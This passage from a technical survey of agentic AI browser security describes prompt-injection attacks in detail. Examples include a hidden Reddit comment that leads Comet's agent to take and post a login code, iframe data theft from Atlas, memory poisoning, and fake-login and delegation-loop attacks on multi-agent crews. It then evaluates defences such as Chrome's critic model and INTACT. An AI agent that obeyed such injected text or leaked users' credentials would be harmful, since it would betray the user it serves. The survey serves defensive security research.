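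These rates are far above the 2.64% that Anthropic measured for Claude Fable 5.1 in a browser. The models differ, but the wording of the attack may also matter. Hossen's note read like ordinary office procedure and contained no instruction to abandon the task. The test service also had very weak safeguards, since it asked for neither a password nor a second confirmation. The summary scenario is stronger evidence than the setup scenario, where the task invited the agent to follow the guide. In both scenarios, the outside party would keep its access after the agent stopped.

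A malicious browser extension can trick the agent into misusing its access (a "confused deputy" attack) without any hostile text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw, reported by Manifold Security in July, that let forged clicks start any of nine built-in tasks in Claude's extension, including reading the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high by default and critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking", because Claude would then read the data silently.

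### The login-code attack on Comet

*Agentic Browser Security* (Chaikin and Sahib, August 2025) described an attack that used every main part of Perplexity's Comet. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. The attacker aimed to take over the user's Perplexity account, which required the user's email address and a one-time code that Perplexity sends by email.

| Step | What happens | Parts used |
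|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker posts a Reddit comment with instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag. | None |
| 2 | The user opens the Reddit page and clicks the button for a summary. Comet sends the page's text to the model, including the hidden comment. | Page-reading component |
| 3 | The model takes the comment for part of the user's request. | Model |
| 4 | The agent opens the user's Perplexity account page and reads the email address. | Action and page-reading components, Perplexity session |
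| 5 | The agent opens Perplexity under a slightly different address, where the existing login does not apply, and requests a login code. | Action component |
| 6 | The agent opens Gmail and reads the code. | Action and page-reading components, Gmail session |
| 7 | The agent replies to the comment with the email address and the code. | Action component, Reddit session |

The attacker only has to read the reply and log in. After clicking the summary button, the user does nothing more.

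The same-origin policy did not prevent this because it limits what a script on Reddit can read from other sites, and here the agent carried the code from one site to another. The agent acted as a confused deputy, using the user's sessions on behalf of a stranger.

Without access to Gmail, Comet could not have read the code, though it could still have leaked the email address. If it had been unable to open pages or write replies, the comment could at most have changed the summary. Blocking the reply alone would probably not have prevented the theft, since an agent that can open any URL has another way to send data out.

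Brave reported the flaw on July 25, 2025, and Perplexity made a first fix two days later, which Brave found incomplete. A test on August 13 suggested that Perplexity had fixed the flaw, and Brave published the details a week later. Brave then found that Comet was still partly vulnerable to this kind of attack and reported it again. These results are more than a year old and apply to an early version of Comet.

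### What seven browsers let their agents reach

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested how much of the separation between websites remains when a browser has an agent. They examined seven products on a Mac in late January and early February 2026, and tested ChatGPT Atlas with and without its agent mode.

The test pages contained invented facts about a person named Alice. The main page listed cats as animals she liked, and an iframe inside it listed horses. If the agent included horses when asked which animals Alice liked, it had read the iframe. Other pages tested tabs, passwords and hidden text in much the same way.

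| Product | Reads iframes from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Reads masked passwords | Types text for the user | Runs its own scripts in pages | Uses chat history from other tabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Atlas, ordinary chat | No | Through chat memory | No | With permission | No | Yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | No | Yes | No | Yes |
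| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | No | Except passwords | No | Yes |
| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No | No | No |

A "yes" means that the agent did something at least once, and a "no" means that it failed or refused in repeated attempts, though another prompt might have worked. The researchers often could not tell whether the software made an action impossible or the model declined to do it. They could tell in Firefox, which displayed the exact text it sent to the model, and that text did not mention the iframe.

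The four agents that read iframes from other origins did so whenever the user asked about the surrounding page. This helps with summaries but places two sites' content in one observation. The products that did not read such iframes also ignored iframes from the page's own site, where the same-origin policy would have allowed access. Copilot restricted its access to iframes but read other tabs freely.

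When a user has typed a password but not yet submitted it, the field shows dots on the screen, but the DOM contains the actual characters. Atlas in agent mode and Claude for Chrome reported those characters, so an attacker who could direct either agent might obtain the password.

Claude for Chrome was the only agent that ran its own scripts, which it did at the researchers' request in both the main page and an iframe from another site. Roesner and Kohlbrenner consider running scripts the most dangerous capability because a script can do almost anything the page's own code can. Claude could run them because it was an extension with access to all sites, whereas browser makers built the other agents into their own browsers.

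Chat data can also cross between sites. Gemini and Copilot kept the current conversation when the user moved to another tab, and Claude could do so with permission. Atlas, Gemini and Comet also drew on earlier conversations, but not reliably.

### One attack and three sets of preconditions

To steal data across origins, an attacker needs an agent that reads content from another site, follows the attacker's text and can send data out. The researchers completed such an attack only on Atlas in agent mode. In that attack, the user asked for a summary of a page that contained an iframe from another site. The page contained instructions for the agent to include the iframe's content in the summary and enter the summary in a form, which was then automatically submitted to the attacker.

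The attack also worked in reverse, with an iframe stealing content from the page around it. This version is more worrying because the iframe could be an advertisement on a page that shows the user's email. The first version is harder to use on real sites because sites with private data often refuse to load inside another site's page or cannot use the user's cookies there.

Gemini in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet could read the other site's content and type text into forms, but the researchers found no injected text that worked on them. They tried only a simple injection, asking each agent to take any actions specified by a page that contained instructions to fill in two text fields. Atlas in agent mode filled them in, while the other three refused. Claude later followed instructions inside an iframe to change the page around it, but only after the user had confirmed the action.

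LayerX's BioShocking game, which dates from about the same time, may have been the missing part, since it had worked on both Comet and Claude's extension. No one appears to have combined the game with the iframe tests, so theft through an iframe in those two products remains an inference.

All the vendors had more than 60 days' notice before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft gave responses that the researchers call thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it did not contain a complete prompt injection attack. That objection is partly fair, since the injected text was a simplified example, but Atlas did carry one site's content to another and submit it. The paper records no reply from Anthropic, Perplexity or Firefox. The University of Washington later reported that Perplexity had also declined the report, and that Anthropic and Firefox had still not responded.

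An agent can also move data between sites without an attack. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, tested five browsers and six models, mostly on artificial web pages. In one type of task, the user asks the agent to summarise a page and write the summary into a text box on it. If the summary includes text from another site's iframe, the outer site receives data that its own scripts could not have read. They also tested attacks in which the user first works with private data on one page and then visits another that contains hostile text. These tests combined ten kinds of page containing private data with five kinds containing hostile text. The browsers often moved data across origins, both with and without an attack. Some users would probably accept the accidental transfers, but users have no chance to refuse them.

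### After Atlas

The only complete attack in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's study affects Atlas, which no one can use any more. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* that the browser built into the ChatGPT desktop app can log in to accounts and download files, so it has at least some of the parts that the Atlas attack needed. No one seems to have published results of the iframe, tab and password tests for this built-in browser, OpenAI's cloud browser or the ChatGPT extension.

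The closest evidence concerns another part of the desktop app. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes a flaw in ChatGPT's preview of HTML content. Specially prepared content could bypass Lockdown Mode, a stricter security setting, and send chat data to an attacker. According to Capstone Technologies Group's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass Exfiltrates Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), the security company Check Point found the flaw and OpenAI fixed it on September 18, 2026. In Trail of Bits' terms, the preview was an outgoing channel that Lockdown Mode had failed to close. The flaw is weak evidence about whether the built-in browser keeps websites apart.

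The results for other products are also dated. Google added form filling to Gemini while the tests were under way. Claude for Chrome did not save its conversations at the time, but the side panel that replaced it does, so the "no" for chat history is probably out of date.

### Memory poisoning

An attacker can also mislead an agent by giving it a false fact to remember, which is called memory poisoning. The text on the attacker's page doesn't have to look like a command. The agent only has to read the page once and store the false fact.

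Roesner and Kohlbrenner give the example of a fake bank website with a false telephone number. The agent may recognise the site as fraudulent during the visit and warn the user. But if the number enters its chat history or memory without that warning, the agent may later give it to the user as the bank's real number, and the user would then call the attacker. The attack works even if the agent has no logged-in session and clicks nothing.

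The weakness arises when a fact is separated from its source. Software that condenses old conversations into short notes may keep a statement but drop the address of the site it came from. Near the end of the tests, the researchers asked Comet which animals Alice liked. It listed seven, collected from several pages and earlier conversations. Atlas also mixed up the contents of tabs that the researchers had asked it to keep separate.

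These results show that some agents mix facts from different sites. The researchers did not plant a false fact and retrieve it later, so the bank example is an inference from the mixing. Commands can enter memory in the same way. Researchers at the University of Washington describe a Reddit page containing an instruction for the agent to post the user's bank number on its next visit. The agent might refuse at first but obey later if its memory no longer records that the instruction came from Reddit.

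### One agent or several

Some developers split an agent into several, each with its own role and tools. This could improve security, because an agent that reads strangers' web pages would not need access to passwords. But it also adds messages between agents, and the agent that takes the final action may not have the reason another agent requested it.

*From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) compared a single agent with a crew of seven. In the crew, a dispatcher assigned each request to one of five specialists, such as a shopper or a file handler, and only a credential manager could read the saved passwords. Both setups used the same task, model, browser and overall set of tools. The attacker controlled only web content.

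The researchers designed three attacks:

- In the fake login attack, the user asks the agent to answer an email and visit a product link in it. The link opens an imitation of Amazon's login page at another address.
- In the fake repair attack, a shop's checkout shows an error. A forum post recommends saving the session data in a file and uploading it to a "validation" site, which belongs to the attacker.
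- In the delegation loop, one site asks for the agent's role in the crew. A second site then uses this role to make another agent hand a task back to the first, until the software crashes.

Each attack ran 12 times under each of three conditions: normal instructions, extra security instructions, and an additional planning step. The table gives the percentage of attacks that fully succeeded across all three conditions.

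| Attack | Design | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake login | One agent | 97 | 100 | 100 | 11 |
| Fake login | Crew | 100 | 100 | 92 | 69 |
| Fake repair | One agent | 6 | 53 | 75 | 58 |
| Fake repair | Crew | 58 | 75 | 47 | 67 |
| Delegation loop | Crew | 0 | 69 | 83 | 50 |

Averaged over the four models, the fake login succeeded against 77% of single agents and 90% of crews. The fake repair succeeded against 48% of single agents and 62% of crews. Results varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 mostly resisted the fake login as a single agent but not as a crew. The separate credential manager did not help, because it accepted the shopper's request without checking the page's address.

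GPT-5.2 was the exception in the fake repair attack, but its crew was not really more careful. When attacks on the GPT crews failed, it was mostly because an agent wrongly concluded that the crew lacked a tool it needed, a mistake that would also interrupt a legitimate task.

Extra security instructions helped single agents more than crews. They reduced the success rate of the fake repair to zero for three of the four models when run as single agents, but for only one when run as a crew. The additional planning step did not reliably help either design, and in some runs it seemed to make the agents more likely to treat the attacker's task as genuine.

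A delegation loop needs more than one agent, so connecting several agents clearly made this attack possible. The attack stops the task but doesn't steal passwords. The crash depends on how CrewAI, the software that connected the agents, handles unfinished requests, and other software might keep running. The rates for the fake login attack are also a poor guide to how commercial products would do, because the test agents could read saved passwords directly, while password managers normally check a site's address before they fill anything in.

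*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 designs. The attacker was the user, who gave the system harmful tasks, including ones a single agent would usually refuse. The study therefore measures misuse rather than prompt injection, but it does test whether agents still recognise harm after a task has been divided. These are some of the results for GPT-4o on 100 harmful and 42 ordinary browser tasks.

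| Design | Harmful tasks completed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10% | 92.9% |
| Planner and one executor | 5% | 83.3% |
| Planner and two specialists | 38% | 95.2% |
| Planner and four specialists | 31% | 97.6% |
| Four specialists in a chain | 16% | 95.2% |
| Four specialists that communicate freely | 7% | 81.0% |

A planner with one executor was safer than a single agent, mainly because the planner refused more often. With specialists, the planner broke the task into small steps, and an agent that receives only an instruction to click a button has little reason to refuse. Specialists that communicated freely could see the whole task and completed fewer harmful tasks. Sharing all the agents' memory made little difference to how many harmful tasks they completed.

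The completion rate for harmful tasks also depended on the model. In designs with specialised roles, GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of these tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 at most 7%. But the rate for Qwen3-VL rose from 9% with one agent to 40% with two specialists. The 38% rate for GPT-4o is therefore unlikely to apply to the best current models.

Two smaller comparisons do involve hostile web text. *MUZZLE* (2026) found that Agent-E, which separates planning from browsing, completed the attacker's whole task more often than Browser Use. Agent-E's planner learned only whether each step had succeeded, whereas Browser Use sometimes recovered partway through. There were only four or five runs per attack. *LoginTrap* (2026) found that phishing-style attacks worked on both Browser Use and Skyvern, which has a separate agent for checking results, though some designs required more attempts. Both comparisons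 used GPT-4o.

Splitting an agent adds places to attack, and its effect on the success rate depends on the design and the model. In Malla and Siby's study, restricting passwords to one agent in the crew helped little, because any other agent could ask for them.

### What each part adds

In the table, "measured" marks a result from a test or working demonstration, often on an older product. "Inferred" marks a conclusion drawn from how the parts work.

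| Part | What it adds to the attack surface | Attacks that need it | What remains possible without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page-reading component | Strangers' words in the model's input (measured) | Injection through web pages (measured) | Injection through emails from a connector (inferred) |
| Access to iframes and other tabs | Several sites' content in one context (measured) | Theft by an embedded advertisement (measured on Atlas, inferred for three others) | Theft by an agent that opens the other site itself (measured on Comet) |
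| Model | Text that works as a command or a deception (measured) | Prompt injection (measured); memory poisoning (inferred) | Direct commands from a malicious extension (measured) |
| Action component | An outgoing channel and the power to change accounts (measured) | Leaks through addresses and forms; forged actions (measured) | False answers (measured); poisoned memory (inferred) |
| Logged-in sessions | The user's authority on each site (measured) | The Comet login-code attack; forged approvals (measured) | Leaks of the conversation; false answers (measured) |
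| Saved passwords | Credentials that an attacker can use elsewhere (measured) | The fake login attack (measured) | Misuse of sessions that are already open (measured) |
| Connectors | A second route to email, calendars and files (inferred) | Theft from services with no open web session (inferred) | Theft of the same data through a logged-in web page (measured) |
| Agent memory | Facts from one site in answers about another (measured) | Memory poisoning (inferred) | Attacks that finish within one task (measured) |
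| Additional agents | Requests that lose their original context (measured) | The delegation loop (measured) | Theft of passwords and session data from a single agent (measured) |

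## How browsers and agent software limit the damage

Training makes the model less likely to follow an attacker's text. Limits enforced by code restrict what the agent can do when the model follows it anyway. If the harness refuses to open any site outside a fixed list, a hostile review can persuade the model completely and the agent still won't open the attacker's site. The chance of a particular harm is the product of two factors:

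```
P(harm) = P(model is misled) × P(software carries out the action | model is misled)
```

Training lowers the first factor, but a new wording can raise it again. For some actions, code can reduce the second factor to zero regardless of the wording.

Code can fail because of bugs, such as one that let browser extensions use the Gemini panel's access to files and the camera. Google fixed that bug with one update in January 2026, but no update makes a model immune to further prompt injections.

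Many limits combine code with a model's judgement. For example, when a second model judges the agent's actions, code can guarantee that this model never sees the web page, but not that it judges correctly. The table sorts the main limits by the part of the agent they restrict.

| Part | Limit | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Page-reading component | Leaving out sites and frames unrelated to the task | A model's choice of sites, enforced by code |
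| Model | A second model that checks each action | A model's judgement, with its input restricted by code |
| Model | Showing the model one page element at a time | Code |
| Action component | Lists of permitted sites and addresses; only the functions an element really has | Code |
| Personal data | Hidden passwords, separate profiles, no logins | Code and the user's settings |

### Chrome's design

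Google's agent in Chrome, called auto browse, uses most of these limits together. Parker (2025), a member of Chrome's security team, described the design in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* on December 8, 2025. Google launched the agent on January 28, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026).

The design first limits which websites the agent can use. For each task, a gating function decides which of the origins proposed by the main model are relevant, and sorts those into a read-only set and a read-writable set. The agent can read pages from both sets, but can click and type only on pages from the read-writable set. Chrome leaves iframes from any other origin out of what it sends to the model, so the model never receives most advertisements. The model can also use pages that the user has shared with it.

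In the restaurant example, the review sites and the calendar would be read-only, and the booking site would be writable. A hostile review could not make the agent type the user's appointments into a form on the attacker's site, because that site would not be writable. The review could still make the agent type them into the "special requests" field of the booking form. The sets also don't help when one site supplies both the hostile text and the private data, as in the Instagram attack.

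The gating function does not receive web content, so a page cannot influence it directly. Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that Google has not explained how the function determines relevance or how well it resists malicious input.

A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action the main model proposes. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered page content, and decides whether the action serves the user's goal. If it rejects the action, the main model gets feedback and makes a new plan. After repeated rejections, the agent can return control to the user.

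The critic would probably have stopped the login-code attack on Comet, since summarising a Reddit thread doesn't require opening an account page or requesting a code. It would have more trouble with Hossen's setup guide, because the user had asked the agent to complete any pending tasks, and adding an outside address for billing events could look like one of them. The critic's narrow view makes it harder for the page to manipulate it, but also hides evidence that something on the page is wrong.

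Because a web address can carry stolen data, code also checks the addresses that the model generates and permits only known, public ones. This blocks an address that ends in the user's name. The check does not seem to cover words that the agent types into a site's search box, which Trail of Bits used to send data out another way.

Chrome protects personal data mainly by asking the user for confirmation. The agent has to ask before it opens any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical portals, and before it signs in with Google's password manager. The password manager fills in the password itself, so hostile text cannot make the model repeat it. The agent also "will try to pause" before a purchase, a message or another consequential step, but this is not guaranteed because a classifier first has to recognise the step as consequential. When the agent pauses, it asks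 for permission or has the user complete the step.

Another classifier checks every page for prompt injection while the main model works, and can block actions that result from it. Google tests these defenses with automated attacks, mostly attacks that could reach many people through social media posts or advertisements. Parker gives no success rates for these attacks, so outsiders can't tell how much each layer contributes.

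### What Chrome enforces now

The first version tracked only the writable set, which fits the tests in early 2026 in which Gemini in Chrome read iframes from other origins. Google's later statements don't settle whether Chrome now enforces the readable set too. In April, Bawa (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* that the team was tuning the agent's defences based on real use. In August, Berschadski (2026) wrote in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome limits an agent to origins strictly relevant to the task, but did not distinguish reading from writing.

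The public source code of Chromium (2025) is more specific. In a copy from June 2026 or earlier, Chromium makes these checks when the agent moves to another page:

1. If a company's administrator has explicitly allowed or blocked the address, Chrome follows that setting.
2. A safety list can allow or block a move from one particular site to another.
3. If neither applies and the new page has the same origin as the current one, the move goes ahead.
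4. For any other address, Chrome checks whether the site is sensitive. If it is, the user has to confirm the move, unless they have already confirmed that origin during the task.
5. If the site is not sensitive and the agent has no earlier permission to use it, Chrome can ask a server or the user to approve the new origin.

The last check would determine whether a site is relevant to the task. It is off by default in this copy of the Chromium code, so the agent can open a new site that isn't on any list without approval. Comments in the code also describe a trial mode in which Chrome requests a verdict from the server but only records it, which would let Google measure how often the check would interrupt users. Another setting blacks out iframes from other sites in screenshots, but it is part of a screenshot method that is also off by default.

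This shows that the checks on sensitive sites were further along than the limit on which sites the agent may read. It doesn't prove which protections Chrome's users have, because Google can change such settings remotely and the critic may run on its servers. Without newer tests, users should assume that Gemini in Chrome can still read an embedded frame from another site.

### INTACT

Even a complete readable set would let some third-party content through, because Chrome decides by origin what the agent can read. Browsers treat 58.7% of third-party elements as having the site's own origin, and Iqbal points out that these elements would pass Chrome's check. Iqbal based this criticism on Google's description of the design and did not test it on Chrome's agent.

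Iqbal's own system, INTACT, published in October 2026, starts by recording where each element came from. Before a page loads, INTACT adds a script that wraps the browser functions other scripts use to create and change elements. Each time a script calls one of these functions, INTACT records which script it was. If it can't identify the script, it treats the result as untrusted.

INTACT also records what each element can do, without considering the words in it. It distinguishes ten interactions, such as clicking and typing, and thirteen effects, such as opening a page or sending a request. It uses 76 rules to assign these from the element's type and attributes, and 14 more to adjust them to the surroundings. For example, text inside a link can be clicked because the link can, while a disabled button loses all its interactions.

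The model then plans the task without ever choosing from the whole page. INTACT cuts the page into pieces of about 1,500 characters, and the model picks the piece where the task can best be done. It then goes through that piece one element at a time. For each element, it receives:

- the user's request
- the element's own markup and text
- a log of the operations chosen so far, without the text of the other elements
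- a note on whether the element is inside a form

Suppose the user wants to search a shop for paper towels. The log shows that the agent has just typed into a field in the same form, and the current element is a button labelled "Search". The model determines that the task needs a click. INTACT's code applies the click to the current element, so the model does not specify where to click. If a hostile note elsewhere on the page contains an instruction to press "Delete account", the model's output for that note can therefore only lead to an action on the note itself.

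The harness checks each step. It rejects a click on an element that doesn't support clicking, and it asks the user before acting on any third-party element.

In Iqbal's example, a checkout page contains a payment company's form in an iframe. The company has added a field outside the visible area, with a prompt asking for the names of the items in the cart. A conventional planner receives the whole page as input and types the names in. INTACT's planner can't, because its input doesn't include the item names when it chooses an action for that field.

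### How INTACT performed

Iqbal inserted one attack into each of 1,091 real web pages. Each attack told the agent either to act on a different element or to type data from the page into the attacker's field. The model, gpt-6-luna, was told to obey injected instructions even against the user's wishes, so the test measures what a model that obeys an attack can still do. A conventional planner, using the same model, received the whole page in one call. The table combines attacks on the site itself with attacks on other third parties.

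| Attack | Where the attacker's text was | Attacks | Conventional planner | INTACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on another element | The site's own document | 272 | 72.4% | 0.7% |
| Act on another element | An iframe from another origin | 273 | 75.8% | 2.2% |
| Type data into the attacker's field | The site's own document | 273 | 79.1% | 43.6% |
| Type data into the attacker's field | An iframe from another origin | 273 | 64.8% | 4.8% |
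| All | – | 1,091 | 73.1% | 12.8% |

The last two columns measure slightly different things, because a step in the conventional planner's column would go ahead, while a step in INTACT's column would at most lead to a request for the user's consent. In the eight cases in the first two rows of INTACT's column, the model tried to click on the attacker's note, which wasn't clickable, so the harness would have rejected the step.

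INTACT did worst when the attacker's field and button were in the site's document. A "Continue" button looks like the next step of a form when the model is shown nothing else. In 101 of the 132 attacks of this second type that got through, the planner only proposed clicking that button. INTACT's planner never copied the data the attacker wanted, while the conventional planner copied it in 345 of 546 attacks.

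The figure for the conventional planner is probably too low. Iqbal took 20 of the attacks that the planner had not followed and repeated each one twice. The planner followed 18 of them at least once.

### What INTACT costs

INTACT's plans sometimes lacked elements that the task needed. Iqbal had a model judge whether the elements in each plan could do what the user had asked. It judged only the conventional plan appropriate on 40 of the 1,091 tasks (3.7%). But it was uncertain about roughly a third of the plans, often because it could not see the next page. Among the 611 tasks where it reached a verdict on both plans, the share was 6.5%. The same model had also written the plans, and no one carried them out.

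INTACT's plan contained every step of the conventional plan on only 66% of tasks, counting links to the same address as equal. The judge rated 10% of INTACT's plans inappropriate, compared with 4.9% of the conventional ones. Many of the missing steps only dismissed cookie banners or used elements outside the part of the page that INTACT had chosen. But some losses follow from the design, because a planner that sees one element at a time can't compare two prices or two restaurant ratings.

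| Median per task | Conventional planner | INTACT |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 1 | 55 |
| Cost | $0.0021 | $0.0045 |
| Planning time | 2.5 seconds | 83.2 seconds |

INTACT took a median of 34 times as long per task as the conventional planner. This comparison leaves out seven pages on which INTACT needed more than 15 minutes. Iqbal estimates that running many of the calls in parallel would reduce the median time to 12.5 seconds, but has not built this version.

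INTACT also covers only attacks within one page, so it does not cover the login-code attack on Comet, which passed through several sites. It treats everything from the site's own server as trusted, and that usually includes reviews and Reddit comments. Such a comment still could not direct a click to another element, but the agent could follow a link in it without asking the user. A page's scripts could also tamper with the recording, because INTACT's script runs with the same rights as theirs. Building the recording into the browser would prevent this.

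### Labels and maps from the website

Untrusted Content Masking depends on accurate labels for outside content, which come from the site's owner or a language model. Iqbal doubts that owners could label everything, because third-party scripts add elements while the page is open and owners don't always know what those scripts load. After labelling, a single model still plans over the whole page, so unlabelled outside text can influence any action. INTACT gets its labels from the browser and keeps the elements apart even when a label is wrong.

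ceLLMate relies on the website in a different way. It requires each site to publish a map that gives the meaning of the requests a browser can send to it, such as "read messages" or "transfer money". The agent's software can then permit some requests and block others. A map of this kind describes what an action means, which INTACT does not attempt. INTACT can tell that a button sends a request, but not that the request is a purchase. The disadvantage is that a site without a map gets no protection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also point out that the policies have to be correct and that writing them is extra work for web developers. INTACT runs on an ordinary browser and needs nothing from the site, so it could protect users on sites that take no interest in agents.

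### The restaurant booking under strict isolation

Trail of Bits proposes a rule that needs neither labels nor a model's judgement. The harness keeps a list of the origins whose content has entered the conversation, and the length of the list decides what the agent may do:

- With no origins on the list, the agent can send requests anywhere.
- With one origin, it can send requests only to that origin.
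- With two or more, it can't send any requests, because the harness can't know which origin influenced the model.

A web search returns text from many sites, so it counts as several origins under the rule and can run only while the list is empty. The table shows how the rule applies to three ways of booking the restaurant.

| Approach | Step | Origins already on the list | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
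| Search first | Search for sushi nearby | None | Yes |
| | Open a restaurant's site | Several | No |
| Calendar first | Open the calendar | None | Yes |
| | Search for sushi nearby | Calendar | No |
| User supplies the restaurant and time | Open the restaurant's booking page | None | Yes |
| | Send the form to the restaurant | Restaurant | Yes |
| | Send the form to a reservations company instead | Restaurant | No |

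The agent can't complete the original request, whatever order it takes the steps in, because the request requires combining information from different sites. It can make the booking only after the user has done most of the work by checking the calendar and choosing a restaurant that takes reservations on its own site.

The rule would have stopped the login-code attack at its first move to another site, because the conversation already contained text from Reddit. It would not have stopped the Instagram attack if the agent sent the data through Instagram's own chat, because that chat's origin is already on the list.

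A user could get around the restriction by splitting the task into separate conversations. The agent would read the calendar in one, and the user would then type "Saturday after 18:00" into the next. The second conversation would not contain the rest of the calendar unless the agent's memory carried it over. This is fairly safe because a person decides which fact passes between the sites, but it removes much of the reason for having an agent.

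Chrome's origin sets are a compromise between this rule and no limit. They would permit the whole booking, but they rely on a model to choose the sites.

### Keeping accounts out of reach

The user or the developer can also limit which accounts the agent can use. Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser or a minimal browser engine, without the user's cookies, history or stored data. Hostile text then can't make the agent read the user's accounts. It also can't log the user's own browser in to the attacker's account, an attack that Trail of Bits demonstrated. The user can sign in again for a task that needs an account, which adds work but makes the access deliberate.

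| Measure | What it prevents | What an attacker can still do | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No logins | Use of any existing session | Make the agent give false answers; steal the conversation or facts from memory | The agent can't check email or order goods until the user signs in |
| Separate profile with few logins | Use of accounts outside the profile | Misuse the accounts in the profile and any connectors | The user has to maintain two profiles |
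| Blocked site categories | Visits to banks and other listed sites | Misuse email, social media and unlisted sites | The agent can't do any task on the blocked sites |

Logged-out operation is the strictest of these measures. Atlas's agent mode could work logged out, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that switching to the logged-in state was a persistent setting. A user who switched for one task would therefore have kept their accounts exposed during later tasks.

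Blocking categories of sites requires the least effort from the user. Claude for Chrome blocked some sensitive sites entirely, including banks, while Chrome asks the user first. Neither approach protects email very well, because email is one of the things people most want an agent to handle. An attacker who can read a mailbox can often obtain login codes and reset passwords. The attack on Comet used Reddit, Gmail and a Perplexity account, and a block on banks and clinics would not have covered any of them.

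A separate profile falls between the two and works best when the user sets it up for particular tasks. A profile with a single shopping account, for example, limits an attacker mostly to that shop.

All three depend on the browser itself being secure. Trail of Bits found that many agentic browsers run versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security fixes. An attacker could use an injection to send the agent to a page that exploits a known flaw. A separate profile might not help then, but a browser on the provider's server would at least keep the attacker off the user's computer.

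Trail of Bits also suggests replacing broad tools with one tool for each service, such as a tool that can only use Gmail. This gives the harness fewer possible actions to check, but an agent might need dozens of such tools and would have none for an unfamiliar site.

### Asking the user

When code can't clearly permit or forbid an action, most designs ask the user. This can work well even when the model has failed. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, the agent's request for confirmation stopped several simple injections. But the protection depends on the user reading the question. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite research on browser and Windows warnings, published between 2007 and 2010, which found that people often don't notice or obey warnings and that frequent prompts lead to less secure behaviour. These older studies didn't involve agents, and the problem may be worse with agents because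 people use them to pay less attention.

An agent could show the user the exact text it passes to the model, including any hidden text. Trail of Bits considers this useful for short content but expects people to accept long documents without reading them.

Asking the user less often seems more promising. INTACT's plans for ordinary tasks had 3,466 steps. Under Iqbal's rules, 48% of these steps have external effects that no one can undo, such as sending a request. Asking about each of them would have interrupted the user about three times for every two tasks. INTACT asks only about third-party elements, so it would have interrupted the user on 112 of the 1,091 tasks. On 58 of these, the question was about a cookie or privacy dialog. On another 22, it was about a second domain belonging to the site itself, such as samsclubimages.com for Sam's Club. Most of the questions would therefore have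 been false alarms, which could teach users to click "Allow".

If users approved every request without reading it, 132 of the 1,091 attacks (12.1%) would go ahead with INTACT, compared with 73.1% with the conventional planner. Isolation accounts for most of the reduction in successful attacks, and user confirmation stops some of the rest.

The protection also depends on what the user approves. The Chromium code stores the user's approval of a sensitive site for the rest of the task, so that the user isn't asked twice. If the user lets the agent open their bank's site to check a balance, hostile text that the agent reads later in the same task could send it back there without another question about the site. Chrome would still try to stop before a payment. When it asks the user to take over and complete the payment, the user sees the real page, with its address and total, and has to press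 the button. That is harder to do absent-mindedly than approving a short question in a side panel, though a convincing fake shop could still deceive the user.

### Whether to use these browsers yet

Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that the software around the model has to keep websites separate from one another, because training the model can't give guarantees and users can't be expected to watch every step. They found that the software often failed to do this. They call the current products a significant step back for browser security and recommend that users avoid them for now.

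Google accepts part of this. Parker writes that a model exposed to web content is inherently vulnerable to injection, and that the layers are meant to make attacks difficult and costly. Google also offers up to $20,000 to researchers who breach the agent's security boundaries, and Chrome's automatic updates can deliver fixes quickly. Berschadski adds controls for companies. An employee's agent can't open data that the employee isn't allowed to see, though this does little against a confused deputy, which misuses access that the employee does have. Chrome's history also marks the pages that the agent opened in the background, which helps people find out afterwards what happened.

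How much several layers help depends on whether they fail together. Suppose each of three layers misses one attack in ten. If they fail independently, one attack in a thousand gets past all three:

```
0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001
```

If several defences all miss the same one in ten attacks, combining them still lets one in ten through. Chrome's main model and its critic are both built on Gemini, so they may share some weaknesses, although the critic's restricted input should reduce the overlap. The address check and the hidden password rely on ordinary code and would fail for different reasons. Google's argument for combining defences is therefore reasonable in principle, but the company has not published measurements of how well the combination works.

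The advice to avoid these browsers is also somewhat dated. It is based on tests from January and February 2026, the only complete attack was on Atlas, and models have become more resistant since. The advice still seems right for an agent that runs in a profile with the user's main email account, where one successful attack can expose many other accounts. It is too strict for an agent that compares prices on public pages in a browser with no logins, connectors or memory, because an attacker could steal little beyond the conversation.
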